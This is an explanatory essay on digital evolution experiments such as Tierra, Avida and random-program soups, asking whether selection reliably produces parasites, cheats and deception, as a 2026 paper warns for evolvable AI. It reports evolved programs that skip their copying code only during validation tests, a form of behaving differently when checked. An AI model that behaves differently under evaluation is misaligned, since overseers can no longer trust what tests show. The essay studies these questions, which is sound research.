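# Drives and Goals That Emerge from Selection: Digital Evolution, Instrumental Convergence and AI Training

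## What does it mean for abilities to be selected, and what would count as a drive?

Selection is any process that keeps, copies or strengthens some variants more than others because they do better by some criterion. Natural evolution, animal breeding and much of machine learning work this way. Nobody specifies how the resulting system should work internally. Variants that meet the criterion persist, along with whatever internal mechanisms they have, so the system may acquire dispositions that nobody intended. Since around 1990, researchers have studied selection in digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a virtual computer.

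This work entered the debate about AI risk in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry claimed in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (PNAS) that where selection arises from an open environment, even very simple systems of selfish replicators "reliably" produce parasites and cheats, along with deception and manipulation. Critics dispute how close AI is to that condition, but the claim about very simple systems can be checked against more than thirty years of experiments.

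### A sorting network, designed and evolved

Evolution needs heredity, variation and selection. Heredity means that a copy resembles its parent, variation means that copies sometimes differ from one another, and selection means that some of those differences affect how many further copies a variant leaves. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that none of this requires DNA or living matter. A computer can copy a data structure, change parts of the copy at random, and then copy some of the results more often than others.

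Sorting networks allow a clean comparison between design and selection. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order, and shorter lists are better. *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) recounts how people shortened the list for sixteen numbers by hand. In 1962, Bose and Nelson had a general method that needed 65 steps, which they conjectured was the best possible. Two years later Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, needed only 63. In 1969 Shapiro reduced the number to 62 and Green to 60.

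Hillis instead filled a parallel computer with 65,536 candidate networks and scored each by the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly. He discarded the worse half, spliced the survivors' lists together to make the next generation, and changed about one site in a thousand at random. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges. He then let the test inputs evolve as well, scoring each set of tests by how many of them the network at the same location failed, and the best network had 61.

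Green's network is still one exchange shorter, so selection did not beat design. The two differ in how much the maker knows afterwards. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis recalled programs he had evolved to sort numbers. He could see every line of code, he said, "but I couldn't explain how they worked". Every step of selection had depended only on what the programs did, not on how they did it.

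### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory late in a short life, found a compact way to write down what selection does to a population. Let *z* be some trait that one can measure, and let *W* be fitness, the number of copies a variant leaves. A bar over a letter means the population average, and E also means an average. Then the change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

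Δz̄ = Cov(W, z) / W̄ + E(W Δz) / W̄

The first term, the covariance, is selection. It equals the average of the product *Wz* minus the product of the averages of *W* and *z*, and it is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is transmission bias, in which Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring.

In a made-up example, four programs copy themselves, and the shorter ones do so faster. Two of the four also carry a tag, a stretch of code that has no effect.

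| Program | Length in instructions (z) | Copies left (W) | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | yes |
| B | 70 | 1 | no |
| C | 60 | 2 | no |
| D | 50 | 4 | yes |

The average length is 65 and the average number of copies is 2. The products of *W* and *z* are 80, 70, 120 and 200, which average 117.5. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 2 × 65 = 130, leaves a covariance of −12.5, and dividing by 2 gives −6.25. If every copy is exact, the average length falls from 65 to 58.75. Averaging the lengths of the eight offspring directly gives the same figure.

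Suppose instead that D copies itself sloppily, and its offspring are on average four instructions longer than it is. Only D contributes to the transmission term, with 4 × 4 = 16. Averaged over four parents that is 4, and divided by mean fitness it is 2. The average length now falls by 4.25, to 60.75. If length is not inherited at all, every offspring has an expected length of 65, whatever its parent's length. The transmission term is then +6.25, which exactly cancels selection, so the average length is expected to stay at 65 even though D still leaves the most offspring.

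Half the parents carry the tag, and so do five of the eight offspring, so its frequency rises from 50% to 62.5%. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance of 0.25 divided by 2 is 0.125. The tag spreads only because the fastest copier happens to have it. Biologists call this a correlated trait, one that changes under selection because it is tied to another trait that affects reproduction. A disposition can spread in the same way, even if it doesn't help its bearers and no one selected for it.

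The equation is a mathematical identity, so it predicts nothing on its own. Its critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning football needs to hear exactly that. He values the equation because it defines selection for any kind of population, biological or not. That seems right, but it also limits how far the mathematics can support the PNAS claim. The equation implies that cheating will increase if cheats leave more copies, but whether they do depends on their environment, and only experiments or a detailed model of that environment can settle it.

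### Who sets the criterion

A horse breeder decides which horses mate. Similarly, a researcher who wants a robot that walks can write a fitness function, a score that determines which variants the computer copies. The score could be the distance a robot covers before it falls. This is the breeder setting, in which people choose the criterion and control the copying. Hillis's networks belong here even after he let the tests evolve, because he wrote the rules that scored both the networks and the tests. Reinforcement learning also loosely belongs here, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward that people specified.

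In the ecosystem setting, no score decides which organisms reproduce. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that compete for processor time to run their code and for memory to hold it, and fitness here just means leaving descendants. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, preferred this setup because organisms under artificial selection "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". He expected freely evolving organisms to discover ways of exploiting each other that no programmer would think of.

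The boundary is less sharp than the two names suggest. Müller and colleagues describe fitness in ecosystem evolution as "emergent, rather than human-determined". Boudry quotes the phrase in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* but adds that such systems are open only in the sense that people do not directly impose the selection pressures. People still wrote the rules under which some programs make more copies of themselves than others.

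### Who does the copying

Experiments also differ in where the ability to copy comes from, and this affects what they can show.

In most evolutionary simulations, the evolving things are passive data, and the experimenter's code copies whichever ones pass selection. Hillis's simulation copied its networks this way. Such experiments can reveal a great deal about what a score rewards, but they cannot show a program taking over its neighbour's copying machinery, because the programs have no such machinery.

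Other experiments start from a hand-written ancestor, a program that already copies itself. The ecologist Thomas Ray first ran Tierra, a virtual computer with a shared memory typically of 60,000 instructions, in January 1990. He released into it a self-copying program 80 instructions long, whose mutated descendants compete for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no task. Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, also runs self-copying programs that make copying errors and compete for space and processor time. Its users can also reward programs for performing chosen calculations by giving them extra processor cycles, which speed up their copying (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023, *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*). An Avida experiment with such rewards therefore mixes the two settings, because competition determines which programs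 spread but the experimenter gives some of them an advantage.

The most demanding experiments start without a self-copying program and wait for one to arise. Ray (1993), in *How I created life in a virtual universe*, recalls discussing this in 1989 with Steen Rasmussen, who was mixing machine instructions in a "primordial soup" in the hope that self-replication would appear. Ray wrote his first organism himself because he wanted to know how life grows complex once it exists, whereas Rasmussen wanted to know how it starts. Avida can be used to study both questions. Its default ancestor is hand-written, and *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015) compares that ancestor with replicators that nobody wrote. C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, also used Avida to study how self-copying programs originate.

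### A drive without a goal

Tierra's ancestor finds its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, allocates a block of memory, copies itself there and splits the copy off. It searches only once, then repeats the other steps "in an endless loop" (Ray, 1995).

This is enough for a drive, if a drive is a stable disposition to bring about some kind of outcome, whether or not the system represents that outcome. A goal, by contrast, is an outcome that a system represents and chooses its actions to reach. The ancestor holds a little information about itself, such as where it starts and stops, but nothing in its eighty instructions represents a future with more copies in it, and the program never compares one way of copying with another.

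An agent with the goal of multiplying would look for another way to do so if its usual method stopped working. The ancestor, by contrast, would keep running its loop even if a change in the rules made the loop useless. Its lineage might still get past the obstacle if a mutant happened to copy itself by other means and left more descendants. The search for an alternative would then have taken place across the population over generations, not within any single program.

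Ray also built this drive into the ancestor himself. A drive counts as a product of selection only if the ancestor lacks it and it spreads because it helps its bearers leave more copies or because, like the tag, it is tied to something else that helps them do so.

Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, draws the line between drive and goal differently, defining a living being as one that pursues its own goals through purposeful behaviour. Those goals include, at minimum, self-construction and self-preservation, so every bacterium has goals on this definition. Ray's 1993 essay describes hosts that "trick" their parasites and creatures that become "trusting", although he also wrote that evolution works "mindlessly". This vocabulary is probably harmless among specialists, but it makes it easy to confuse the claim that selection fills a population with programs that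 live off their neighbours and the claim that a program wants what its neighbours have and will work out new ways to get it. The two claims need different evidence, and most digital evolution experiments bear on the first. The deception in the PNAS claim likewise requires no intention, only a behaviour that spreads because it misleads another organism.

### What "reliably" has to mean

Müller and colleagues write that selfish replication "reliably" produces parasites and cheats. This is a stronger claim than saying it sometimes does, which few people would dispute, and it can be checked by counting how often parasites and cheats appear.

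The first thing to count is runs. A run is one population, started once and left to evolve. If an outcome appears in the only run anyone made, its true rate could still be as low as 5% at the usual 95% confidence. If it appears in all of ten runs, that lower bound rises to about 74%, and in all of thirty, to about 90%. Much of the best-known evidence in the field is reported without the number of runs. Lehman and colleagues put out a call for surprising results, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes. They take the diversity of the anecdotes as a sign of how common such surprises are. The anecdotes show that surprises have happened in many different laboratories, but not how often, because the collection leaves out the runs in which nothing odd occurred.

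Runs of a single system also share its peculiarities, so it matters how many systems show the same result. A hundred runs of Tierra all use the same instruction set and memory rules. Avida is a separate system but a fairly similar one. In both, each organism is a string of machine-like instructions with its own virtual processor, and it reproduces by copying that string into newly allocated memory. Agreement between the two is some evidence that a result is general, but agreement with a system built quite differently would be stronger evidence.

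Experiments also differ in how much the experimenter built in. Hillis's networks are a mild example. Most of the best known networks for sixteen numbers begin with the same 32 exchanges, so he started every candidate with those in place, and he set the minimum length at 60 because Green had already found a network of that length. The built-in design was more consequential in Tierra, where Ray wrote that the operating system and the instruction set together "determine the topology of possible interactions between individuals", including parasitism. A jump instruction in Tierra specifies a pattern instead of an address, and the system searches memory in both directions for the nearest match. Ray borrowed the idea from the way protein molecules find each other, to make his programs easier to evolve. But the nearest match may be in a neighbour's code, and Tierra's parasites depend on being able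 to read and execute that code, although only its owner can write to it.

By this measure, the experimenter can supply the ancestor, at least when testing the PNAS claim, because that claim starts from selfish replication and concerns what follows. If the experimenter also supplies the means for a particular exploit, part of the outcome is built in, and the result is weaker evidence about replicators in general. The claim also lists several outcomes that need to be counted separately, so a memory full of parasites is not yet evidence of deception.

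## Does self-replication appear when nobody builds it in?

Tierra and most Avida experiments begin with a hand-written program that copies itself, so they cannot show whether self-copying would arise without that help. Other experiments start with a memory full of random code. Self-copying programs have appeared in several of these systems, though how easily they appear depends heavily on the programming language.

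### A soup of random programs

The best-known recent experiment of this kind is *Computational Life*, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google published in 2024. Knierim, Versari and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, re-examined it in *BFF* (2026).

The "soup" is a large collection of random strings, each 64 bytes long. Every string is also a program in BFF, a dialect of the deliberately tiny language Brainfuck. Most byte values do nothing. The others are instructions that move two heads along the string, change the byte under a head, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or form loops. The computer then repeats one procedure:

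1. It picks two programs at random and joins them end to end, making a string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the joined string as a single program, up to a fixed number of steps. The code can rewrite any of the 128 bytes, including its own.
3. It cuts the string in the middle and returns both halves to the soup in their new state.

No step in this procedure scores or copies programs. At first, the interactions only scramble bytes. But if a program happens to contain code that copies its own 64 bytes over its partner's half, the soup holds two such programs after the pair is cut apart, and each can do the same to its next partner.

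A rough calculation shows how fast copiers can spread. Suppose a soup holds 100,000 programs, each takes part in one pairing per round, and a copier succeeds whenever it comes first in its pair. It comes first half the time, so the number of copiers grows by about half each round, and the descendants of a single copier make up half the soup in under thirty rounds. The other programs cannot recover their numbers because they don't copy themselves. Before the first copier, the soup has variation but hardly any heredity, so selection gets going once a program leaves offspring that resemble it.

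Real copiers do worse than this because mutations damage them and because, when a lone copier comes second in a pair, its partner's code may overwrite part of it before it has made any copies.

In the 2024 experiments, copiers took over in about 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup, because near-identical strings compress to a much smaller file than random ones. This method misses copiers that appear and then die out, so Knierim and colleagues built a direct test. They placed a candidate program next to random bytes, ran the pair, moved the offspring into first position and continued for five generations. They then repeated the whole chain with other random bytes. A program counted as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes were consistently preserved. Across 100 runs, the first replicator to pass this test appeared after an average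 of 2.5 million interactions.

### Where the first copier comes from

The 2024 paper argued that pairing programs is an effective way to find replicators. Fragments of code might copy and join one another until they form a working copier. Knierim and colleagues used the new test to compare this process with chance.

Each interaction changes two programs, so 2.5 million interactions amount to 5 million programs tested. When the researchers sampled programs at random, with every byte value equally likely, they needed 29 million to find a self-replicator, about six times as many as in the soup. But most byte values are not instructions in BFF, and when half the bytes were instructions, 450,000 random programs were enough. Also favouring the byte value 64 cut this to 94,000, because that value makes it easy for the two heads to start exactly one program length apart, as copying requires.

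The comparison is a little unfair, because people who knew the language chose those mixes. The team also tried mutating existing programs at rates similar to the soup's rate of change. With all byte values equally likely, this took between 200 million and 950 million programs, far more than the soup needed. With the best mix, it took between half a million and 1.9 million. So random change can need fewer programs than interaction, but only if enough of the bytes are useful.

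In a further experiment, the researchers cancelled any interaction that combined fragments beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later under the tightest limits, but they could no longer take over. In BFF, chance can therefore produce the first replicator, and interaction allows it to spread. Even when the researchers banned copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting, 40% of runs had produced a replicator after 50 million epochs.

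This need not hold everywhere. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) describes a toy machine language in which replicators can arise only after earlier interactions have created the right conditions. Those interactions use an operation that the replicator itself does not use.

### How rare copiers are in Avida

Avida's designers supplied a hand-written ancestor partly because they assumed that no random process would find a replicator (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015, *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*). The number of possible programs makes this assumption seem reasonable. One standard ancestor has 15 instructions, each drawn from the 26 in Avida's language. If all 15 had to be exactly right, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

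Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested a billion random programs of that length and found 58 replicators, all different. Most of the instructions in a replicator turn out not to matter. To measure how much does matter, they use the formula

I = −log₂₆(Nₑ / N)

where *N* is the number of possible programs of a given length and *Nₑ* is the number that replicate. The result is the number of instructions that effectively have to be right. For programs of length 15 it is about 5.1, so finding a replicator is roughly as hard as typing one particular five-letter word by accident. Longer programs are not necessarily worse. A billion random programs of length 30 included 106 replicators, because the essential instructions can sit in more places.

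Eight-instruction Avida programs are short enough that C G and colleagues could test all of them, about 209 billion, and they found 914 that replicate. No seven-instruction program does. All 914 contain the same three instructions: one reserves memory for an offspring, one copies a single instruction and moves both heads forward, and one splits the offspring off. Avida's designers built these into the language, so a random program only has to arrange ready-made parts. Adami and LaBar give an extreme example: if a single symbol meant "replicate the entire sequence", replicators would be very easy to find.

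The mix of instructions matters about as much in Avida as in BFF. Adami and LaBar counted how often each instruction occurred in their 58 replicators, then generated another billion programs with those frequencies and found 14,495 replicators.

| Random programs tested | Programs per replicator found |
|---|---|
| BFF, 64 bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| BFF, 64 bytes, best hand-picked mix | 94,000 |
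| Avida, all programs of 8 instructions | 228 million |
| Avida, 15 instructions, all equally likely | 17 million |
| Avida, 15 instructions, mix taken from known replicators | 69,000 |

In both systems, a better mix improves the odds a few hundredfold. The Avida result is somewhat circular, because its mix came from replicators the researchers had already found.

A replicator that arises by chance may also be a poor starting point for further evolution. C G and colleagues let each of the 914 replicators evolve in ten separate populations. The replicators fall into two families with different copying code. Almost all of them became better at reproducing, but only one family evolved the ability to perform calculations that Avida rewards.

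### Coreworld and Amoeba

Rasmussen's "primordial soup" was an earlier attempt to get replication from random code. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) ran it on VENUS, a simulator they adapted from Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other. The system became known as Coreworld. Its memory is a ring of instructions of ten kinds. The MOV instruction copies another instruction to a different address, sometimes with an error, and SPL starts a second point of execution.

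The team first learned that human-written programs, both their own and those written for Core War, were too brittle for the noise and died out. Memories that started completely random mostly settled into simple loops. The more interesting runs began with a hand-written replicator, which soon broke down but left short copying loops behind. In some of these runs, large masses of MOV and SPL formed and spread through the memory, the MOVs copying instructions and the SPLs keeping them running.

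These masses were very robust, but they did not make true copies of themselves. The mixture of instructions persisted while their order kept changing, so heredity was weak at best. The researchers believed that a biased mix of instructions would have worked as well as the hand-written seed. Since the runs they describe used the seed, Coreworld is only partial evidence that replication arises unaided.

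Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories got further with Amoeba, a system modelled on Tierra. The first version had a memory of 1,000 slots, 700 of them holding random instructions and the rest empty, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted in Tyler's *Modelling of abiogenesis* (1996). For a later version, Pargellis chose 32 instructions so that a random sequence would need nine essential ones to copy itself. But colonies of about 200 members appeared in which some members had only seven. Like Avida's designers, Pargellis had misjudged what replication requires. A program normally needs code to keep its instruction pointer, which marks the instruction to run next, from leaving the program. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) explains that colony members could do without that code because they shared pointers with their neighbours.

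A newer version of Amoeba has no write protection, so any program can overwrite any other. It also has pattern-based addressing, as in Tierra, and an added source of randomness. In *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017) observed spontaneous replicators in this version, although researchers had expected such changes to make them very unlikely. During an initial period of self-organisation, some instructions became more common than others, and then short blocks of code spread through the memory. Some of these blocks finally combined into replicators.

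In Amoeba, the soup's own activity produced the first of those steps, which is the kind of bias that people had to supply in the BFF and Avida searches. The later steps look like the gradual assembly that Knierim and colleagues found unnecessary in BFF. The two results are compatible if replicators are harder to reach by chance alone in Amoeba, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent blocking experiment there.

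### When copying shares a program with a task

The BFF, Coreworld and Amoeba experiments gave their programs no tasks. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, an 8-bit microprocessor from the 1970s. The programs occupied 32 separate grids, or niches, each with its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so the harder polynomials require loops of repeated addition.

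In every epoch, each program has a one in 64 chance of a random byte changing. The computer then picks programs for a test called validation. It runs each one by itself with a number from 0 to 15 in one of the processor's registers, which are small storage slots, and reads the answer from another register. If the program answers correctly for three different inputs, its probability of interacting rises from 0.3 to 1. Interactions work as in BFF. The computer joins two programs, runs them for up to 512 instructions and cuts the result in half. The partner is usually a neighbour on the same grid, but in 5% of cases it can come from any niche.

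In Cicala's soup, passing validation gives a program more interactions but does not copy it. A program that calculates perfectly but cannot copy itself lasts only until a copier overwrites it. In Avida, by contrast, the reward for a task directly speeds up copying. Cicala's soup still mixes the breeder and ecosystem settings, because the researchers chose the polynomials and rewarded correct answers.

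The first successful copiers were long chains of alternating Load and Push instructions. Load puts two bytes into a register, and Push writes them into the partner's half. Each pair of instructions copies only two bytes, so a copier needs its entire length to copy itself and has no room for arithmetic. As these copiers spread, they overwrote the programs that had been solving tasks, so the number of tasks solved fell.

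Later, copiers that used the Z80's LDIR instruction replaced the earlier copiers. LDIR repeats until it has copied a whole block of memory. A working LDIR copier can fit in four bytes, which leaves 28 for other code. After LDIR copiers took over, the number of solved tasks recovered and then kept growing.

The tasks appear to explain only part of this change. When the researchers removed validation, every program interacted at the full rate, yet LDIR copiers still displaced Load–Push, though more slowly. Compact code has another advantage because mutations are less likely to break it. A random change hits one of the four essential bytes only one time in eight, whereas almost any change to a Load–Push chain matters. Tests with one, four and eight successive mutations confirmed that LDIR copiers kept working much more often. They therefore left more offspring that could copy themselves.

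A second control disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Copiers then appeared that used LDD, an instruction that copies one byte at a time and therefore needs a loop. The tested example takes eleven bytes. With tasks, LDD copiers consistently took over, though much more slowly than LDIR copiers had. Without tasks, they had not finished replacing Load–Push after ten million epochs. So compact copying doesn't depend on LDIR, but where it is harder to reach, it needs the extra pressure from tasks to take over in a reasonable time.

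The team also penalised programs for using too many steps during validation. A program that passed then interacted with probability

p = 1 − C × k / 512

where *k* is the average number of steps it took and *C* is the severity of the penalty. Across 800 runs at eight levels of severity, higher penalties led to shorter running times, mainly because programs acquired an instruction that halts them once they have the answer.

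In a minority of runs, programs came to behave differently during validation than during an interaction. The register that holds the input during validation is non-zero for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, but it is always zero during an interaction. Some programs came to halt only when the register was not zero. Others skipped their copying code during validation, where it used up steps to make a copy that the system then discarded. In two examples, the processor reads the two bytes of the copy instruction, LDIR, as part of a memory address during validation, so nothing gets copied. During an interaction, a jump lands one byte further along, which changes how the processor groups the bytes, and LDIR runs. Conditional halting became more common with heavier penalties, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.21. The difference in behavior doesn't mislead anyone, because the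 programs still give correct answers when tested.

Cicala and colleagues provide much better evidence than the early systems that replication arises reliably. They ran the main setup 2,000 times, and the large majority of runs solved each of the 18 linear tasks. A task counted as solved only if at least 10% of the programs in its niche answered correctly for every input. A solution can hardly become that common unless the programs carrying it copy themselves, so copying must have arisen in most runs. However, BFF and the Z80 soup come from overlapping teams and use the same procedure of joining programs, running them and cutting them apart, so they are not fully independent confirmations.

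### The conditions for a first copier

A system that can run any computation may still be unable to support self-replication. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, prove this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same local rule. Moving "heads" carry out the computation and mark the cells they leave behind. A head halts if it enters a cell that another head has marked. A single head can still run any computation, but heads cannot pass information to each other, and the system cannot sustain non-trivial self-replication. Non-trivial self-replication here requires, at a minimum, a bounded pattern that changes over time and gives rise to any number of copies that change in the same way.

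Code therefore needs a way to write somewhere the result will run as a separate program. In BFF, the Z80 soup and the newer Amoeba, it writes into another program's memory, so making a copy often destroys the other program. Avida instead gives the offspring new memory, and competition comes later, when the offspring takes over a cell and removes any program already there.

Replicators also seem less likely to arise when copying takes many instructions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a language called SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, but none arose in their experiments. This is probably because copying even one number takes several instructions, so a much longer sequence has to form by chance. The runs may also have been too short.

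The number of trials needed depends on how many instructions a program needs to copy itself. In Avida's language, each additional instruction that must be exactly right divides the odds of finding a replicator by 26. A thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, could try every combination of ten instructions in less than two days. For fifteen instructions, the same machines would need the 50,000 years that made a random search seem hopeless. The successful systems required between a hundred thousand and a few hundred million programs per replicator, which is easily few enough to test.

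People set up all of these conditions when they designed the languages and memory rules. The experiments show that a self-replicating program can arise without anyone writing it, but not that a typical computing environment would produce one. Ordinary computers normally prevent programs from overwriting each other. Stepney, whose definition of life also requires agency and open-ended adaptation, judges that there are still "no credible examples" of artificial life made from non-living starting points. The PNAS claim doesn't depend on meeting that definition, because it requires only replicators that compete.

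Most evolutionary algorithms don't meet even that standard, because the experimenter's code does the copying and a variant gains nothing from being able to copy itself. Cicala and colleagues tested the difference by changing their interaction step so that the computer overwrote the second program with an exact copy of the first instead of running the joined programs. They kept the niches, tasks and mutation rate the same.

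The programs that evolved under this rule had no copying code, which left all 32 bytes free for arithmetic. One solution for *n* + 1 had three instructions, whereas a self-copying program for the same task took 15 steps. Over 2,000 runs of each kind, the altered system solved the quadratic tasks more than 96% of the time on average, compared with roughly 50 to 60% when programs had to copy themselves. For the cubic tasks, the rates were 21 to 31% and 4 to 7%, respectively. Self-copying populations reached the same solutions by more varied routes, but that did not make them better at the tasks. When the system does the copying, a program's copying code only takes up space, and selection for correct answers works against it.

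## Do parasites follow once programs can copy themselves?

A program that copies itself must also copy its copying code, which takes time. If it could use a neighbour's copying routine, it could drop its own and reproduce faster. It would then be a parasite, a replicator that uses another's copying machinery or resources to reproduce. Such programs evolved in Tierra and remain the best-known evidence that selfish replication leads to exploitation.

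### How Tierra works

Programs in Tierra's shared memory, which Ray called the soup, can run each other's code but not overwrite it. Each program owns the block it occupies, plus a second block for its offspring while it reproduces. The programs' processors take short turns in rotation. If all turns are the same length, shorter programs have an advantage because they need fewer turns to copy themselves.

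The language has 32 instructions. Two of them do nothing when run and serve as the 0s and 1s in the labels that jumps and calls search for. A jump or call specifies its target's label with the 0s and 1s swapped, so a call followed by 0011 leads to the nearest 1100. The system usually searches no further than 200 to 400 instructions away.

The ancestor begins with the label 1111 and ends with the label 1110, and it uses their addresses to calculate how much memory to reserve for its offspring. Its copy routine starts with the label 1100 and copies one instruction at a time. The ancestor takes 839 steps to make its first copy of itself and 813 to make each later one.

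After about 400,000 steps, roughly 375 programs and their unfinished offspring fill 80% of the soup. A part of the operating system called the reaper then starts removing programs from the head of a queue. Newborn programs join at the back, and programs that make errors move forward, so old and faulty ones tend to die first. The reaper frees their memory but does not erase their code.

Mutations come from three sources. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once every 10,000 steps. It also flips a bit in roughly one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. And instructions occasionally execute incorrectly, for example by adding two instead of one.

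### One flipped bit

Instruction 42 of the ancestor is the third digit of the copy routine's label. If a mutation flips the instruction's lowest bit, the label changes from 1100 to 1110, which is the label for the end of the program. A program born with this mutation finds a false end about halfway along and calculates its length as 45. It reserves space for that many instructions, and its offspring receives only the first 45, which don't include the copy routine.

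The offspring, a short program, can still measure itself, reserve memory and call a copy routine. Its own code contains no 1100, so the call's search continues into the surrounding memory. If an ancestor lies within range, the short program's processor jumps into the ancestor's copy routine and runs it. The processor's registers hold the short program's address and length, so the routine copies the short program. Control then returns to the short program, which splits off the new copy and starts again.

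The parasite harms its host only by competing with it for space. The parasite has an advantage because it has to copy little more than half as many instructions, but the host loses no code or processor time. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) prefer to call these programs cheaters in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*.

Ray wrote the ancestor only to replicate and had not planned for parasites. But the labels he chose for the copy routine and the end of the program differ by a single digit, so one mutation can produce a parasite. If programs spend nearly all their time copying, a full soup should produce that exact mutation by chance roughly once every three to four million steps. This is about what Ray reports, with parasites typically beginning to appear within the first few million steps.

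### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheaters

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. Ray tested this by placing one parasite between two hosts. When the hosts were ancestors, hosts and parasites persisted indefinitely, and their numbers rose and fell in a stable cycle. When the hosts were a resistant 79-instruction type, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. In soups left to evolve freely, programs of this length sometimes dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread.

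Occasionally a parasite of 51 instructions overcame the hosts' resistance. The one Ray examined differed from the 45-instruction parasite by one change, the replacement of a single instruction with seven of unknown origin. It could coexist with the resistant hosts. Ray tested fourteen other parasites of the same length, and none could invade.

Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites, and Ray called them hyper-parasites. One that he analysed differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. Its copy routine jumps into its own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the program that called it. It also measures itself again after every copy, whereas the ancestor measures itself only once. When a parasite's processor runs this code, the hyper-parasite's address and length replace the parasite's in the registers, and from then on the processor copies the hyper-parasite. In this case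 one program does take processor time from another, and hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

The remaining populations consisted of close relatives, and programs of 61 instructions soon dominated them. These programs could reproduce only in groups. At one point in its cycle, each one jumps to a label at the end of the program before it in memory. The processor then continues past the end of that neighbour into the beginning of the program that jumped. This fails unless a similar program lies in the right place, but it allows each program to be 24% shorter than the ancestor.

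Cheats then invaded the groups. One was only 27 instructions long. When it lies between two cooperating programs, it intercepts the processor passing from one to the other. The cheat loads its own address and length into the registers, then passes control to the next program, whose code copies the cheat.

Parasitism and cheating therefore both appeared without anyone programming them, but Ray does not report how many runs reached each stage, and he illustrates most of the later stages with a single program. The evidence is stronger for parasites than for the rest of the sequence, because he describes their appearance as typical.

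### What the parasites depended on

A 45-instruction parasite cannot reproduce alone in the soup, and it does badly when hosts are scarce. As parasites multiply, more of them find no copy routine within the search limit. Their failed calls count as errors, which move them towards the head of the reaper's queue. Once enough parasites have died, the hosts recover. Ray found that, with mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in the same way as predators and prey in standard ecological models.

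The parasites can help other programs survive. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths and no mutation, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

The spread of parasites also depends on how processor time is shared. Small parasites proliferated when the rules favoured short programs, and Ray studied the ecology in detail only under such rules. When he gave large programs more time per instruction, programs usually grew longer, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. A program gains less by dropping its copy routine if being shorter also gets it less time.

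Memory protection has the clearest effect. If programs could not execute each other's code, the flipped bit in instruction 42 would just produce sterile offspring. But with no protection, parasites may soon have no hosts left. Ofria and Wilke recount in *Avida* that programs in Coreworld copied code into each other until no proper self-replicators survived. Tierra's level of protection is between these two extremes.

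Avida keeps each organism's code private, so a program that lost its copy routine could not run a neighbour's. Researchers who want parasites have to switch on a separate mechanism. Fortuna and colleagues describe these parasites as programs that live inside hosts and take their processor cycles. According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, free-living organisms in Avida cannot evolve into pathogens, and pathogens cannot become free-living. Researchers can therefore use Avida to study what happens once parasites exist, but not whether they arise in the first place.

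### Hosts and parasites in Avida

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. Hosts obtained the resources they needed to reproduce by performing any of nine logic functions, and harder functions provided no more resources than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one function, and it then received 80% of the host's processor cycles.

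The language's only built-in logic operation is NAND, and the researchers measured a function's complexity by how many NAND operations it requires. The simplest functions need one and the hardest, EQU, needs five. Every population began with a single host that could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest functions. In half the populations, they added 400 parasites with the same ability after 2,000 updates. An update is the time in which the average host executes 30 instructions, and each run lasted 500,000 updates.

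EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. Hosts could escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites did not perform. Individual parasites evolved to perform four or five functions on average, so hosts gained little protection by alternating between a few easy ones. Most hosts performed only one function, and the functions still unused were increasingly the difficult ones.

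Several further experiments support this explanation:

- The researchers removed all parasites halfway through the runs. Host complexity fell, though it stayed above the level in populations that had never had parasites.
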